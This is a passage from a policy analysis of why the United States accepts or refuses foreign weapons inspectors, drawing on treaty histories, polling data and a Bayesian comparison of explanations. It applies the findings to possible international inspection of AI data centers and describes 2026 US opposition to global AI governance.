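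The same record also fits the sovereigntist view that inspection by a world body is worse than inspection by a rival. The two accounts differ when an international inspectorate would give Washington valuable information. Sovereigntists would still reject it, while a government concerned only with power and information would accept it. The Senate approved the CWC, which is the closest example of such a case.

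### How the other great powers behave

If American culture were the main reason for the exemptions, other powerful countries should have fewer of them. The table compares the five nuclear-weapon states on the CTBT and inspections at home under their own versions of the Additional Protocol. The inspection entries follow Uribe and colleagues.

| Country | CTBT | IAEA inspections at home under its Additional Protocol |
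|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1996; Senate rejected it in 1999 | Yes, outside activities with direct national security significance |
| Russia | Ratified 2000; withdrew its ratification in 2023 | No |
| China | Signed 1996; has not ratified | No |
| Britain | Ratified 1998 | Yes, for work linked to countries without nuclear weapons |
| France | Ratified 1998 | Yes, for work linked to countries without nuclear weapons |

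Russia and China left all the articles on visits by inspectors out of their protocols, which only give the IAEA information, mainly about nuclear exports and joint work with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Uribe and colleagues call the American national security exclusion unique, but they also quote a Russian clause that closely resembles it. That clause is, if anything, broader, because it excludes whatever would endanger Russia's security or its "national interest".

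Russia and China have given international nuclear inspectors less access than the United States has, though neither has a Senate with a two-thirds rule for treaties or a legal tradition descended from the American founders. American culture and institutions therefore can't be necessary for resistance to inspection.

The comparison also creates a problem for the structural claim. Ahdieh (2011), in *A Response to Anu Bradford and Eric A. Posner*, suggested that American power lets the United States get its way, or go its own way, more than Europe or China can. Posner (2011), in *A Response to Robert Ahdieh*, replied that American exceptionalism has traditionally meant more than a difference of degree. Ahdieh's version is more useful here because it can be checked. If exemptions grew with power, the United States would have the largest, but two weaker countries have larger ones in the Additional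 Protocol. The exemptions probably depended on the legal status that all five nuclear-weapon states share and on each government's willingness to use it.

The CTBT is weaker evidence than it appears. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States and China, have ratified it, so Britain, France and Russia could ratify it without exposing a test site to inspection any time soon. Russia ratified it a year after the Senate rejected it, when doing so required little of Russia and made the United States look worse. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to match the American position. India, another large power with nuclear weapons, has never signed.

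Challenge inspections provide even less to compare. All five countries belong to the CWC and have the same duty to accept them, but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. Negotiations on other treaties suggest that China and the United States both wanted a chance to block inspections. Near the end of the test-ban talks, China held out for a rule that would make on-site inspections harder to start, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the executive council to approve each one. In the BWC talks, the United States wanted a majority of the council to approve any challenge investigation.

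Britain and France fit the pattern less well. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that their protocols contain no national security exemption, although they apply only to activities with links to countries without nuclear weapons. One reason may be that both countries were used to foreign inspectors, because Euratom, the European nuclear authority, had long inspected their civilian nuclear plants. Both are also smaller powers, which may gain more from rules that bind everyone.

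### Where the United States still stands out

The United States has gone further than Russia and China in admitting nuclear inspectors. It adopted the standard text of the Additional Protocol, with exceptions only for national security, and listed several of its national laboratories as places the IAEA might visit. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website that follows nuclear disarmament, the United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a visit under the protocol.

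The United States looks less open under ordinary safeguards. One of Hiroshima for Peace's annual surveys listed one American facility under IAEA safeguards, a storage site, and three in China, including an enrichment plant. These numbers do not measure openness very well, because the IAEA chooses from the facilities each country makes available and prefers those where it can learn something useful.

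The more important difference is what the United States asks of others. It was the NPT's strongest supporter, and it pressed for the Additional Protocol after inspectors in Iraq missed a secret nuclear program close to the sites they were visiting. China has generally stressed each country's right to run its own affairs, so few people call it hypocritical when it keeps inspectors out. The American double standard looks larger because the United States demands so much of others, even where it accepts more inspection than its rivals do.

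Power may therefore help to explain why the United States can keep some of its sites closed, as Russia and China do. It campaigns for inspection elsewhere, and sometimes feels obliged to offer access itself, perhaps partly because it believes it has a mission to lead.

American exemptions are also easier to find. A company in the United States can go to court to keep an inspector out, so Congress had to write into law who may enter and who may refuse entry. Russia can deny access without passing a law, as it did to American and British visitors at its biological sites in the 1990s. Comparing written rules probably makes the United States look worse than comparing what inspectors saw.

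### When a great power would open its data centers

If the structural account is right, the United States will admit foreign inspectors when a country of similar strength must accept equal inspection and Washington cannot learn enough by other means. Both conditions held for Soviet missiles.

China is the only country that could plausibly play the Soviet Union's part in an agreement on AI. Satellites can find a large data center from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. If American officials feared what a Chinese company was training and had no good source inside it, they would have a reason to trade access. They would have much less reason if they already knew enough from spies, intercepted messages or the company's published models.

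An AI inspection agreement would be less favorable to the United States than the 1987 INF Treaty, under which it had fewer missiles to destroy than the Soviet Union and more to learn from inspection. The United States has many of the largest data centers and leading AI companies, so inspectors who chose sites by computing power would spend much of their time there. American officials could insist on an equal number of visits in each country, as under New START, but China might object that this would leave more of the American industry uninspected than of its own.

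A world inspectorate would be harder for Washington to accept, because it would open American companies to officials from many countries that had no comparable data centers to open in return. The United States might still agree if that were the only way to get inspectors into China, much as the CWC got them into Russia. It would probably also be more interested if it feared falling behind, because it would then have more to gain from inspecting its rival's facilities. If it were confident of a long lead, it would probably see inspection mainly as a way for others to catch up.

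## American public opinion on verification and international institutions

Since the 1990s, polls have found majority support among Americans for arms control treaties, including the CTBT, which the Senate rejected. Most of the polls that mentioned inspection found majority support for that too, but pollsters have rarely asked directly whether Americans dislike foreign inspectors. If voters did, senators and presidents would have a reason to keep inspectors out even where no secrets were at risk.

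### Polls on three treaties

In February 1997, two months before the Senate voted on the CWC, two polling firms asked 1,000 adults whether the Senate should ratify a treaty to "ban the production, possession, transfer, and use of poison gas worldwide". Eighty-four percent said yes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public strongly favors CWC*. This is probably the poll that reportedly led Jesse Helms to drop some of his demands, so public opinion may have helped the treaty. But the question did not mention inspectors.

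The same firms polled about 1,000 people on the CTBT in June 1999. Joseph Biden told the Senate that 82 percent were in favor and 14 percent against, and that 80 percent of Republicans supported the treaty (Congressional Record). The treaty's supporters had arranged the poll to win over senators, so the results call for some caution.

Days after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, 47 percent of Americans called the vote a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing, according to the Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999). Republicans split evenly, 37 percent to 37. Pew was asking about a decision their own party's senators had just made, so some Republicans were probably judging the vote by who had cast it and had not necessarily turned against the treaty. By March 2004, 85 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to take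 part in the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Survey Says*, so any such effect did not last.

Support for New START in late 2010 polls depended heavily on the wording of the question. CBS News asked about the United States and Russia "coming to an agreement to limit nuclear weapons" and found 82 percent in favor. CNN told people that the two presidents had signed a treaty to reduce each country's weapons, and 73 percent wanted the Senate to approve it. Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Supports Ratification of START Treaty* (2010), which compares these polls, reports that 51 percent of 1,003 adults favored a "nuclear arms agreement with Russia" and 30 percent opposed it. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Question Whether Russia Will Honor New START Treaty* (2010) found the lowest support, with 49 percent of 1,000 likely voters in favor and 37 percent against.

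Republicans opposed ratification by 48 percent to 43 in a Quinnipiac University poll that year, although voters as a whole favored it (Ploughshares' *60% of Americans say Ratify START*). None of the three wordings, as Gallup describes them, mentioned that Russian inspectors would visit American bases.

### Polls on inspectors

Steven Kull, a pollster at the University of Maryland, has asked about inspection more directly. The table gives four questions from two of his surveys, *Americans on WMD Proliferation* (Kull, Ramsay and colleagues, 2004) and *Americans and Russians on Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Disarmament* (Kull, Steinbruner and colleagues, 2007).

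| Date and sample | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, about 520 adults | Should international inspectors have the right to examine biological laboratories in all countries, including the United States? | 92% | 7% |
| March 2004, about 520 other adults | Do you favor such inspections, having read an argument for and an argument against? | 76% | 20% |
| September 2007, about 620 adults | If every nuclear power cut its active weapons to 400, would an international body need to verify it? | 92% | 7% |
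| September 2007, about 620 adults | Should the United States and Russia monitor each other's nuclear weapons and material, which some say would put security at risk? | 44% | 54% |

The first two questions work as a rough experiment because different people answered them. The argument against inspection was that inspectors might pick up information useful to their own countries in biotechnology and biodefense. The argument in favor was that the United States would want the same access to laboratories in Iran, North Korea, Russia and China. Support was 16 points lower among people who had read both arguments. How much the argument against inspection would have reduced support on its own is unclear, because no group read it without the argument in favor.

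An earlier poll had similar results. In late 2001, the advocacy group 20/20 Vision reported that 79 percent of Americans wanted mandatory inspections of possible germ weapons sites, and that 75 percent wanted them even if trade secrets were at risk (Democracy Now!'s *The Bush Administration Is Out of Step* (2001)). The poll deserves less weight because it came from an advocacy group and was released soon after someone mailed anthrax to senators and journalists.

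Most Americans surveyed in 2007 wanted an international body to verify deep cuts, while a majority opposed mutual monitoring with Russia. The US government has shown the opposite preference, accepting inspection by Moscow more readily than inspection by world bodies. The two survey answers aren't fully comparable, because only the question about Russia mentioned a risk to security. Still, they don't support the idea that the government's preference for bilateral inspection came from voters.

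In the same survey, 54 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Republicans, said that arms inspectors had too many limits on what they could do. Many were probably thinking of inspectors in Iran or Iraq, and they may feel differently about inspections in the United States.

### The United Nations and the parties

Americans view the United Nations much less favorably than the inspections it might carry out. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 32 percent said the UN was doing a good job and 63 percent said it was doing a poor one (Semafor's *Americans think UN is doing a poor job, poll shows* (2025)). Three-quarters of Republicans said it was doing a poor job, and 59 percent said it did not play a necessary role in the world. Democrats were evenly divided on its performance but otherwise more positive. The Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans view the United Nations favorably than in 2023*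 (2024) also reported a wide gap between the parties.

American refusals of inspection have not coincided with low public ratings of the UN, however. More than half of Americans said the UN was doing a good job in every Gallup poll on the question from 2000 through 2002, and the Bush administration rejected the BWC protocol in the middle of that period. The rating has stayed below half since March 2003, and the Senate consented to IAEA inspection a year after the drop.

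Putting the UN's name on an agreement may still reduce Republican support for it. In 2007, 58 percent of Republicans opposed letting a UN agency control all plants that process nuclear material, while 39 percent were in favor. Yet Republicans backed a plan for supplier countries to guarantee nuclear fuel to other countries, and their opinion of the IAEA was about the same as the Democrats'. An inspectorate with its own name and a technical job might avoid much of the hostility toward the UN.

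In the most recent poll on UN inspectors, from late April 2026, 40 percent of 1,000 registered voters said the United States should trust an arrangement in which Iran kept a civilian nuclear program under UN inspection, and 44 percent said it should not (Napolitan News Service (2026)). The United States had gone to war with Iran two months earlier, so many of those who said no may have distrusted Iran more than they distrusted the inspectors.

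### What policymakers think voters want

Voters could still be a cause of resistance if politicians wrongly believed they were hostile. For *Misreading the Public*, Kull and Destler (1999) interviewed members of the policy community and found a widespread belief, especially in Congress, that the public had turned isolationist after the Cold War. Policymakers thought Americans opposed foreign aid, disliked the United Nations and did not want to send troops on peacekeeping missions. Kull and Destler called this new isolationism a myth.

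*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim with much more data, using seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 that covered 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public. The professionals included officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists. Across 24 questions, the professionals consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was.

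On domestic issues, politicians tend to assume that voters agree with them. Kertzer and colleagues explain the difference by treating a person's guess about the public as a weighted average:

guess = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar a person thinks the public is to them. Suppose an official's own support for a treaty is 80 out of 100, the stereotyped level of public support is 30, and D is 0.2. The official will guess that public support is 40, even if it is really 75. Foreign policy professionals tend to see ordinary voters as very different from themselves, so their guesses depend mostly on the stereotype.

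The researchers also ran an experiment on how people respond to cues from international organizations. Professionals underestimated how much these cues affected the public, and those with the strongest stereotype of the public as isolationist underestimated public approval the most. A senator who thinks this way might expect an international body's endorsement to have no effect on public support, or to reduce it.

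The stereotype may survive partly because leaders listen to whoever is loudest instead of consulting surveys, as Duck of Minerva's *Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes* (2019) suggests. But this misjudgment does not explain the test ban very well. According to Biden, his colleagues thought the treaty was not high on the public's agenda. They were right about that, but it is different from thinking the public opposed the treaty.

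### How a large majority can have no effect

When Pew polled Americans within a week of the Senate's rejection of the CTBT, half had not noticed the vote, and only 9 percent had heard a lot about the reasons for it. In 2004, 56 percent believed that the United States belonged to the treaty, and 74 percent believed that their government favored international inspection of biological laboratories. Americans who held these beliefs had little reason to press their senators for either policy.

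Even people who know about a treaty seldom choose candidates because of it. Three-quarters of respondents in the 1997 poll said they would support a Senate candidate who favored the CWC, but the question covered only that issue. In a real election they would also consider taxes, abortion and grocery prices. In late 2010, 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that it was very important for Congress to finish work on New START that year, well below the shares who said the same about taxes and unemployment benefits.

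A small group that cares a lot can therefore outweigh a large one that cares a little. Suppose 80 of 100 voters favor a treaty and 15 oppose it. If one supporter and three opponents would change their vote over the issue, a senator who supports the treaty loses a net two votes. The loss is larger in a party primary, where fewer people vote and those who do tend to have stronger views. Richard Lugar, who championed New START, lost his Republican primary in 2012. His support for the treaty was one of several complaints against him, so his defeat is only weak evidence of what other senators might fear.

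Kull thinks a better-informed public would still want more arms control. But he concedes in *Survey Says* that voters are unlikely to look closely at the details, and that some might defer to policymakers if they learned the government disagreed with them. A president can therefore accept inspection without much public opposition, but would also lose little support by refusing it.

### Concern about AI and consent to inspectors

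Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults think so. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

People who worry about AI may not support admitting foreign inspectors. They may prefer that Congress regulate it, and may be more afraid of China getting the technology than of anything an American company is doing.

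The survey question closest to asking whether the United States should admit foreign inspectors to AI companies dates from February 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) asked 3,610 registered voters about a treaty on large-scale AI projects, under which an international agency would check that countries followed the rules. Member countries would have to disclose information about their projects and "agree to inspections". After reading arguments on both sides, 77 percent of respondents and 71 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work for such a treaty.

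This result is encouraging for supporters of inspection, but it doesn't show that Americans would accept foreign inspectors in American data centers. The description referred to "member nations" and omitted the possibility that inspectors might enter an American company or that some of them might be Chinese. The respondents came from opt-in online panels and had just read a briefing on how AI might cause massive harm, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear paid messages from both sides.

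The same Maryland group polled 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74 percent supported a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. The published results do not repeat the question about inspecting AI projects. Support for the weapons treaty was 81 percent in 2024, though that survey covered only registered voters. Three-quarters of Republicans favored the treaty in 2025. A month or so later, the same share of Republicans told Gallup that the UN was doing a poor job. Either many Republicans can support a useful task while disapproving of the body that performs it, or their support for the treaty would weaken once opponents started talking about the UN.

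In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked one of the named options, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

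In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the U.S. government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent, but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent. These answers are only a loose guide to public opinion of an inspectorate, because they concern running an AI system, which is a bigger job than inspecting one.

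None of these polls included a direct question about whether officials of an international agency, some of them Chinese, should be allowed into the data centers of American AI companies. A good survey would put that question to several randomly chosen groups, changing one detail at a time. One group could hear that Americans would get the same access in China, another that inspectors might steal trade secrets, and a third that the president's party supported the plan.

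Public opinion might also matter more than it did for arms control. Few voters noticed the test ban, but AI was already an issue in the 2026 elections. That attention would make it harder for senators to ignore a majority in favor of inspection, but it would also help opponents spread warnings about Chinese inspectors through the media.

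## How well each explanation fits the past decisions

More than four in five Americans supported both the CWC and the CTBT, but the Senate approved the CWC and rejected the CTBT. Public opinion can't explain that difference, and most of the other explanations also fail in some cases. The table compares all six with past decisions. "Predicted" means that someone who knew only that explanation would have expected the outcome, and "contradicted" means they would have expected the opposite. "Silent" means the explanation fits either outcome.

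| Decision | Sovereigntism | Two-thirds rule | Defense and industry pressure | Fear of spying | Great-power position | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC: accepted with limits | Contradicted: the Senate let in a world inspectorate | Predicted: reluctant senators won 28 conditions | Predicted: exporters wanted it and the Pentagon had little to lose | Silent: it explains the escorts but not the consent | Predicted: inspectors also went to Russia, and Washington kept exemptions | Predicted: 84 percent wanted the ban |
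| CTBT: rejected | Predicted: it came with a world inspectorate | Contradicted: it lacked even a simple majority | Predicted: laboratory directors hesitated and no industry lobbied for it | Silent: senators argued about testing and cheating | Silent: the president and the Senate disagreed | Contradicted: 82 percent were in favor |
| BWC protocol: refused | Predicted: it came with a world inspectorate | Silent: the Senate never voted | Predicted: agencies and drug companies had secrets to protect | Predicted: visitors might have learned about biodefense work | Predicted: officials expected to learn nothing useful abroad | Contradicted: most Americans wanted inspections |
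| Fissile material treaty: verification refused in 2004 | Predicted: policy changed with the people in office | Silent: there was no text to vote on | Silent: the secrets were the same in 1999 and 2009 | Silent: the secrets were the same in 1999 and 2009 | Silent: American power had changed little | Silent: it got little public attention |
| Additional Protocol: accepted with limits | Contradicted: no senator opposed IAEA inspectors | Silent: a unanimous vote passes under any rule | Predicted: Washington could exempt defense sites | Predicted: Washington could keep inspectors away from secrets | Predicted: Washington got an exclusion that most countries lack | Silent: it got little public attention |
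| INF and New START inspections: accepted | Silent: no world body, but still foreign officials | Silent: the rule applies to every treaty | Predicted: the Pentagon got to see Soviet and Russian sites | Contradicted: the inspectors came from the main adversary | Predicted: Moscow gave equal access | Silent: polls pointed both ways |

Pressure from the defense establishment and industry scores best, since it predicts five outcomes and contradicts none. Great-power position is second, with four outcomes predicted. Both scores are probably too high, because anyone who already knows the result can usually find an agency or a company whose interests match it. The test ban is the most doubtful case, since the laboratory directors were hesitant but did not oppose the treaty.

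### Refusals before the Senate could vote

On the day Mahley rejected the BWC protocol in Geneva, an unnamed senior official briefed reporters in Washington. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that the official counted about 37 objections on which every agency agreed. The official said the protocol had "zero benefits" and posed serious risks to biodefense, companies' intellectual property and export controls. None of these risks concerned the Senate or the Constitution.

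That supports the view that agencies weighed drawbacks against benefits, although the official may have exaggerated how much the agencies agreed. He said the concerns were precisely the same as under President Clinton, but Ward describes the agencies as sharply divided until 2000.

The fissile material decision is harder to explain by interests, because the US position changed twice while the secrets at stake stayed the same. According to the Arms Control Association, Michael Guhin, an American arms control official, told a conference in January 1999 that routine monitoring of all production plants, together with challenge inspections, could provide effective verification. By 2004 Washington had concluded the opposite and sent experts to Geneva to explain why, according to Scoop's *US Approach to the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2004). Five years later, under a new president, it reversed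 its position again.

The table credits sovereigntism with explaining this because several sovereigntists worked in the Bush administration, but that may be too generous. The Arms Control Association notes that the same administration sought no verification system for its May 2002 arms treaty with Russia, which involved no world body. The START inspections were still running and may have made new ones seem unnecessary. Even so, the administration seems to have doubted negotiated verification, whoever the inspectors were.

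### Inspectors whom Washington can turn away

The Senate approved the Additional Protocol unanimously, after a 19–0 vote in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol*. Jon Kyl, who had opposed the CWC and organized the defeat of the test ban, was still in the Senate. He and his allies could have voted against the protocol if they objected to international inspectorates on principle.

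They may have seen no principle at stake, because the United States has "sole discretion" over when to use its national security exclusion. In January 2004 Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, told senators that the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". A sovereigntist could reasonably conclude that inspectors whom the president can turn away have no real authority over Americans. But a strict sovereigntist should still have objected, because the inspectors work for the IAEA.

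The exclusion was already in the agreement that Clinton's officials signed in 1998, so senators did not have to demand it. President Bush then had more trouble over the agreement with his own agencies than with the Senate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*, the Pentagon's concerns delayed the bill needed to carry out the agreement. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that some officials were still trying to stall ratification after Bush had called for it.

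Bush welcomed the vote as a step toward universal adoption of such protocols, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004). Washington therefore expected a benefit abroad and could limit the burden at home, as both the interest-based and great-power explanations predict.

Less powerful countries can want exemptions too. Ward reports that Pakistan would support the BWC protocol only if a country could refuse a challenge investigation on "national security" grounds, much as the American president can refuse a chemical inspection. Power may better explain why the United States gets such exemptions than why it wants them.

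### Reagan and the Soviet inspectors

Ronald Reagan believed that the Law of the Sea convention, which set up an international authority over seabed mining, threatened American sovereignty. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* recalls with approval that he refused to sign the convention, dismissed the State Department staff who had helped negotiate it, and sent Donald Rumsfeld to urge other governments to reject it. But he also signed the INF Treaty, which brought Soviet inspectors to Utah.

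Sovereigntists can defend both decisions, because the INF Treaty created no authority above the two governments. But Reagan's administration also helped negotiate the CWC, which created a world inspectorate. A government guided mainly by sovereigntist principles would have been unlikely to do that, while one guided by interests might have done it to get inspectors into Soviet chemical plants.

The INF Treaty is also the clearest evidence against fear of spying as the main cause of American refusals. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the Soviet Union surprised American negotiators by accepting their proposal for inspections at "any time and place". The Reagan administration then narrowed the proposal but kept inspections. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits only at specified locations, in order to protect other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities, according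 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

The evidence so far seems to favor interests over sovereigntism. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) describes a way to estimate how strongly evidence favors one explanation of a historical event over another. The method starts with the odds between the two explanations and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

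Let I stand for the interests of the agencies and companies that would host inspectors, and S for sovereigntism. The two pieces of evidence are the refusal of the BWC protocol (R) and consent to the Additional Protocol (C):

final odds of I over S = starting odds × P(R | I) / P(R | S) × P(C | I, R) / P(C | S, R)

The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. We start with equal odds. Sovereigntists would almost certainly have refused the BWC protocol, so P(R | S) is 0.9. The hosts had secrets to lose but might have accepted a deal, so P(R | I) is 0.6. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.67, which slightly favors sovereigntism.

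The probability of consent to the Additional Protocol is 0.6 if interests determine the decision and 0.15 if sovereigntism does, a ratio of 4. Multiplying 1 by 0.67 and by 4 gives odds of 2.67 to 1, or a 73 percent probability that interests are the better explanation. In the next table, one figure changes at a time.

| Change | Odds of interests over sovereigntism | Probability of interests |
|---|---|---|
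| None | 2.67 to 1 | 73% |
| Consent under sovereigntism is 0.05 instead of 0.15 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Consent under sovereigntism is 0.45 instead of 0.15 | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |
| Refusal under interests is 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |

The result depends heavily on whether sovereigntists would accept IAEA inspectors whom the president could turn away. Someone who thinks they often would might choose a probability of 0.45, and sovereigntism would then fit slightly better. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers like these are partly arbitrary, but think writing them down helps people find where they disagree.

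Each likelihood must also take account of the evidence already used. The Bush administration made both decisions. If sovereigntism explains its refusal in 2001, sovereigntists presumably had a lot of influence then, which makes its support for the Additional Protocol a year later less likely under that explanation. Lowering the probability of that support from 0.15 to 0.10 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

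None of this is strong evidence by Fairfield and Charman's standards. They measure evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The starting figures here give about 4 decibels, and even a ratio of 8 to 1 gives only about 9.

### Putting the explanations together

The calculation assumes that exactly one of two explanations, interests or sovereigntism, is true. When causes overlap, Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing mixtures, such as "mostly one" or "both about equally". For inspection, dividing the causes by stage makes more sense.

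Whether a president wants an agreement depends mostly on interests and reciprocity. Fear of spying is part of this, because spying is one of the risks of hosting inspectors. So is great-power position, because it affects what other countries must offer. If the president wants a treaty, the two-thirds rule determines how many reluctant senators must be persuaded, and therefore how many conditions they can demand. Sovereigntists provide much of the language for the objections. Some of the remedies, such as warrants for chemical inspections, directly address their arguments.

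This combination fits four of the six rows largely on its own. It needs an added assumption to explain the CTBT, because Clinton wanted the treaty and the Senate rejected it outright instead of demanding conditions. The Senate did so partly because nobody had negotiated any conditions beforehand. Bower adds that the vote came soon after the Senate acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial, and that many conservatives saw rejecting the treaty as another way to punish him. None of the six explanations accounts for this kind of partisanship.

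The fissile material treaty needs another assumption, that presidents and their advisers disagree about how much imperfect verification is worth.

Other combinations need more assumptions. If a sovereigntist minority used the two-thirds rule to block inspection, we would have to explain separately why 29 Republicans voted for the CWC, why nobody opposed the Additional Protocol, and why the executive branch turned down two agreements before the Senate could. If the United States simply used its power to protect its secrets, we would need other reasons for the 28 conditions on the CWC, the fight between Clinton and the Senate over the test ban, and the changes of policy on fissile material. Counting assumptions is a rough method, since people can divide them up differently, but the difference in number is fairly large.

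An explanation with three parts will naturally fit more cases than an explanation with one, but it could still be wrong. There would be reason to doubt it if a president had pushed for a world inspectorate against the united opposition of the agencies that would host it, or if the Senate had approved a closely contested inspection treaty without demanding anything in return. As far as the public record shows, neither happened in these six cases.

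### Did negotiators give up because of the Senate?

The two-thirds rule may matter much more than this combination allows. Mahley told other delegations in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that even if Washington had been convinced of the protocol's merits, it could not have predicted "with reasonable probability" that the United States would join, and he called the result "a futile effort".

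He also acknowledged that some of the terms needed for ratification "would theoretically allow abuse" by other countries. This suggests that American negotiators demanded protections because they expected the Senate to insist on them, that the protections weakened the protocol, and that officials then rejected it for doing too little. If so, the Senate was partly responsible for the agencies' verdict of "zero benefits."

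Other governments may also hold back concessions because they doubt the Senate will approve the result. Scholars of negotiation often argue that a strict legislature helps its country's diplomats, because other countries will concede more to get a deal ratified. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that strictness can backfire if ratification fails too often. They quote a former State Department legal adviser, who said America's negotiating partners "have no confidence" that the executive branch can get a controversial treaty through the Senate.

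Even the policy change on fissile material can fit this explanation. Democrats and their allies held 49 Senate seats in July 2004 and 60 in July 2009, so President Obama needed far fewer Republican votes than a Democratic president would have needed five years earlier.

However, Mahley also said that American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which they thought most countries would reject, and found that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, removing the protections meant to satisfy the Senate would not have saved the protocol. He had an obvious interest in making this claim, but biologists and weapons inspectors can judge whether it is true.

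The fissile material decision is a bigger problem for this explanation. Senators who voted against the test ban had complained that other countries could cheat. An administration worried about those senators would have asked for stronger verification, or at least kept the earlier US position, but the Bush administration proposed a treaty with no international inspections. Expectations about the Senate probably explain many of the protections that American negotiators demanded in the BWC talks, but they explain less convincingly why the administration abandoned verification in the fissile material treaty.

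## What American officials, legislators and AI companies have done about outside inspection

The Trump administration has rejected international oversight of AI before anyone has drafted a treaty for the Senate to consider. No government is publicly known to have formally asked Washington to admit foreign inspectors to an AI company. The evidence up to December 2026 consists of official statements about international bodies in general, a short agreement with China, several proposals in Congress, and AI companies' arrangements with outside testers. Of these, only the company arrangements have let outsiders examine much.

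People often call all of this "oversight", but objections to it depend on who does the inspecting. A sovereigntist has no reason to object to a federal official in a data center, and a company may worry less about a researcher from an American nonprofit than about a government official, American or foreign.

### The administration and global bodies

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralyzing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the international statement. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected efforts to create a global framework for governing AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" and offered them "innovation sovereignty" instead. By this he meant a country's ability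 to contribute to the next breakthroughs, so despite the name, his argument was about economic growth.

The administration became more specific in September, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios hosted ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, in North Carolina. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington was objecting to any body that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it liked better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia planned to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video.

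Canada had signaled that it would argue for more attention to public safety, but the G20 ministers still reached a consensus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects: policies that favor innovation, technology for prosperity, workforce training, intellectual property, technical standards, and investment in supply chains. None of the six mentions safety testing or oversight. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan notes that governments cite its language when they act at home.

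The consensus did not last long. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that on September 21 Canada, Germany and other countries called for an international body to oversee AI, and that the United States did not join them. The leaders wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Mandatory testing would not necessarily bring foreign inspectors into American buildings, since a national agency could run the tests. But a UN-backed institution with any power to check the results would raise most of the objections that the OPCW did.

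Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, had called it. Kratsios told the other governments that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

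The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China, unlike the United States, as open to international oversight within the UN. Beijing can easily take this position while Washington is blocking the idea, just as Russia could easily ratify the test ban in 2000. Nobody has tested whether China would let UN inspectors into its own AI companies.

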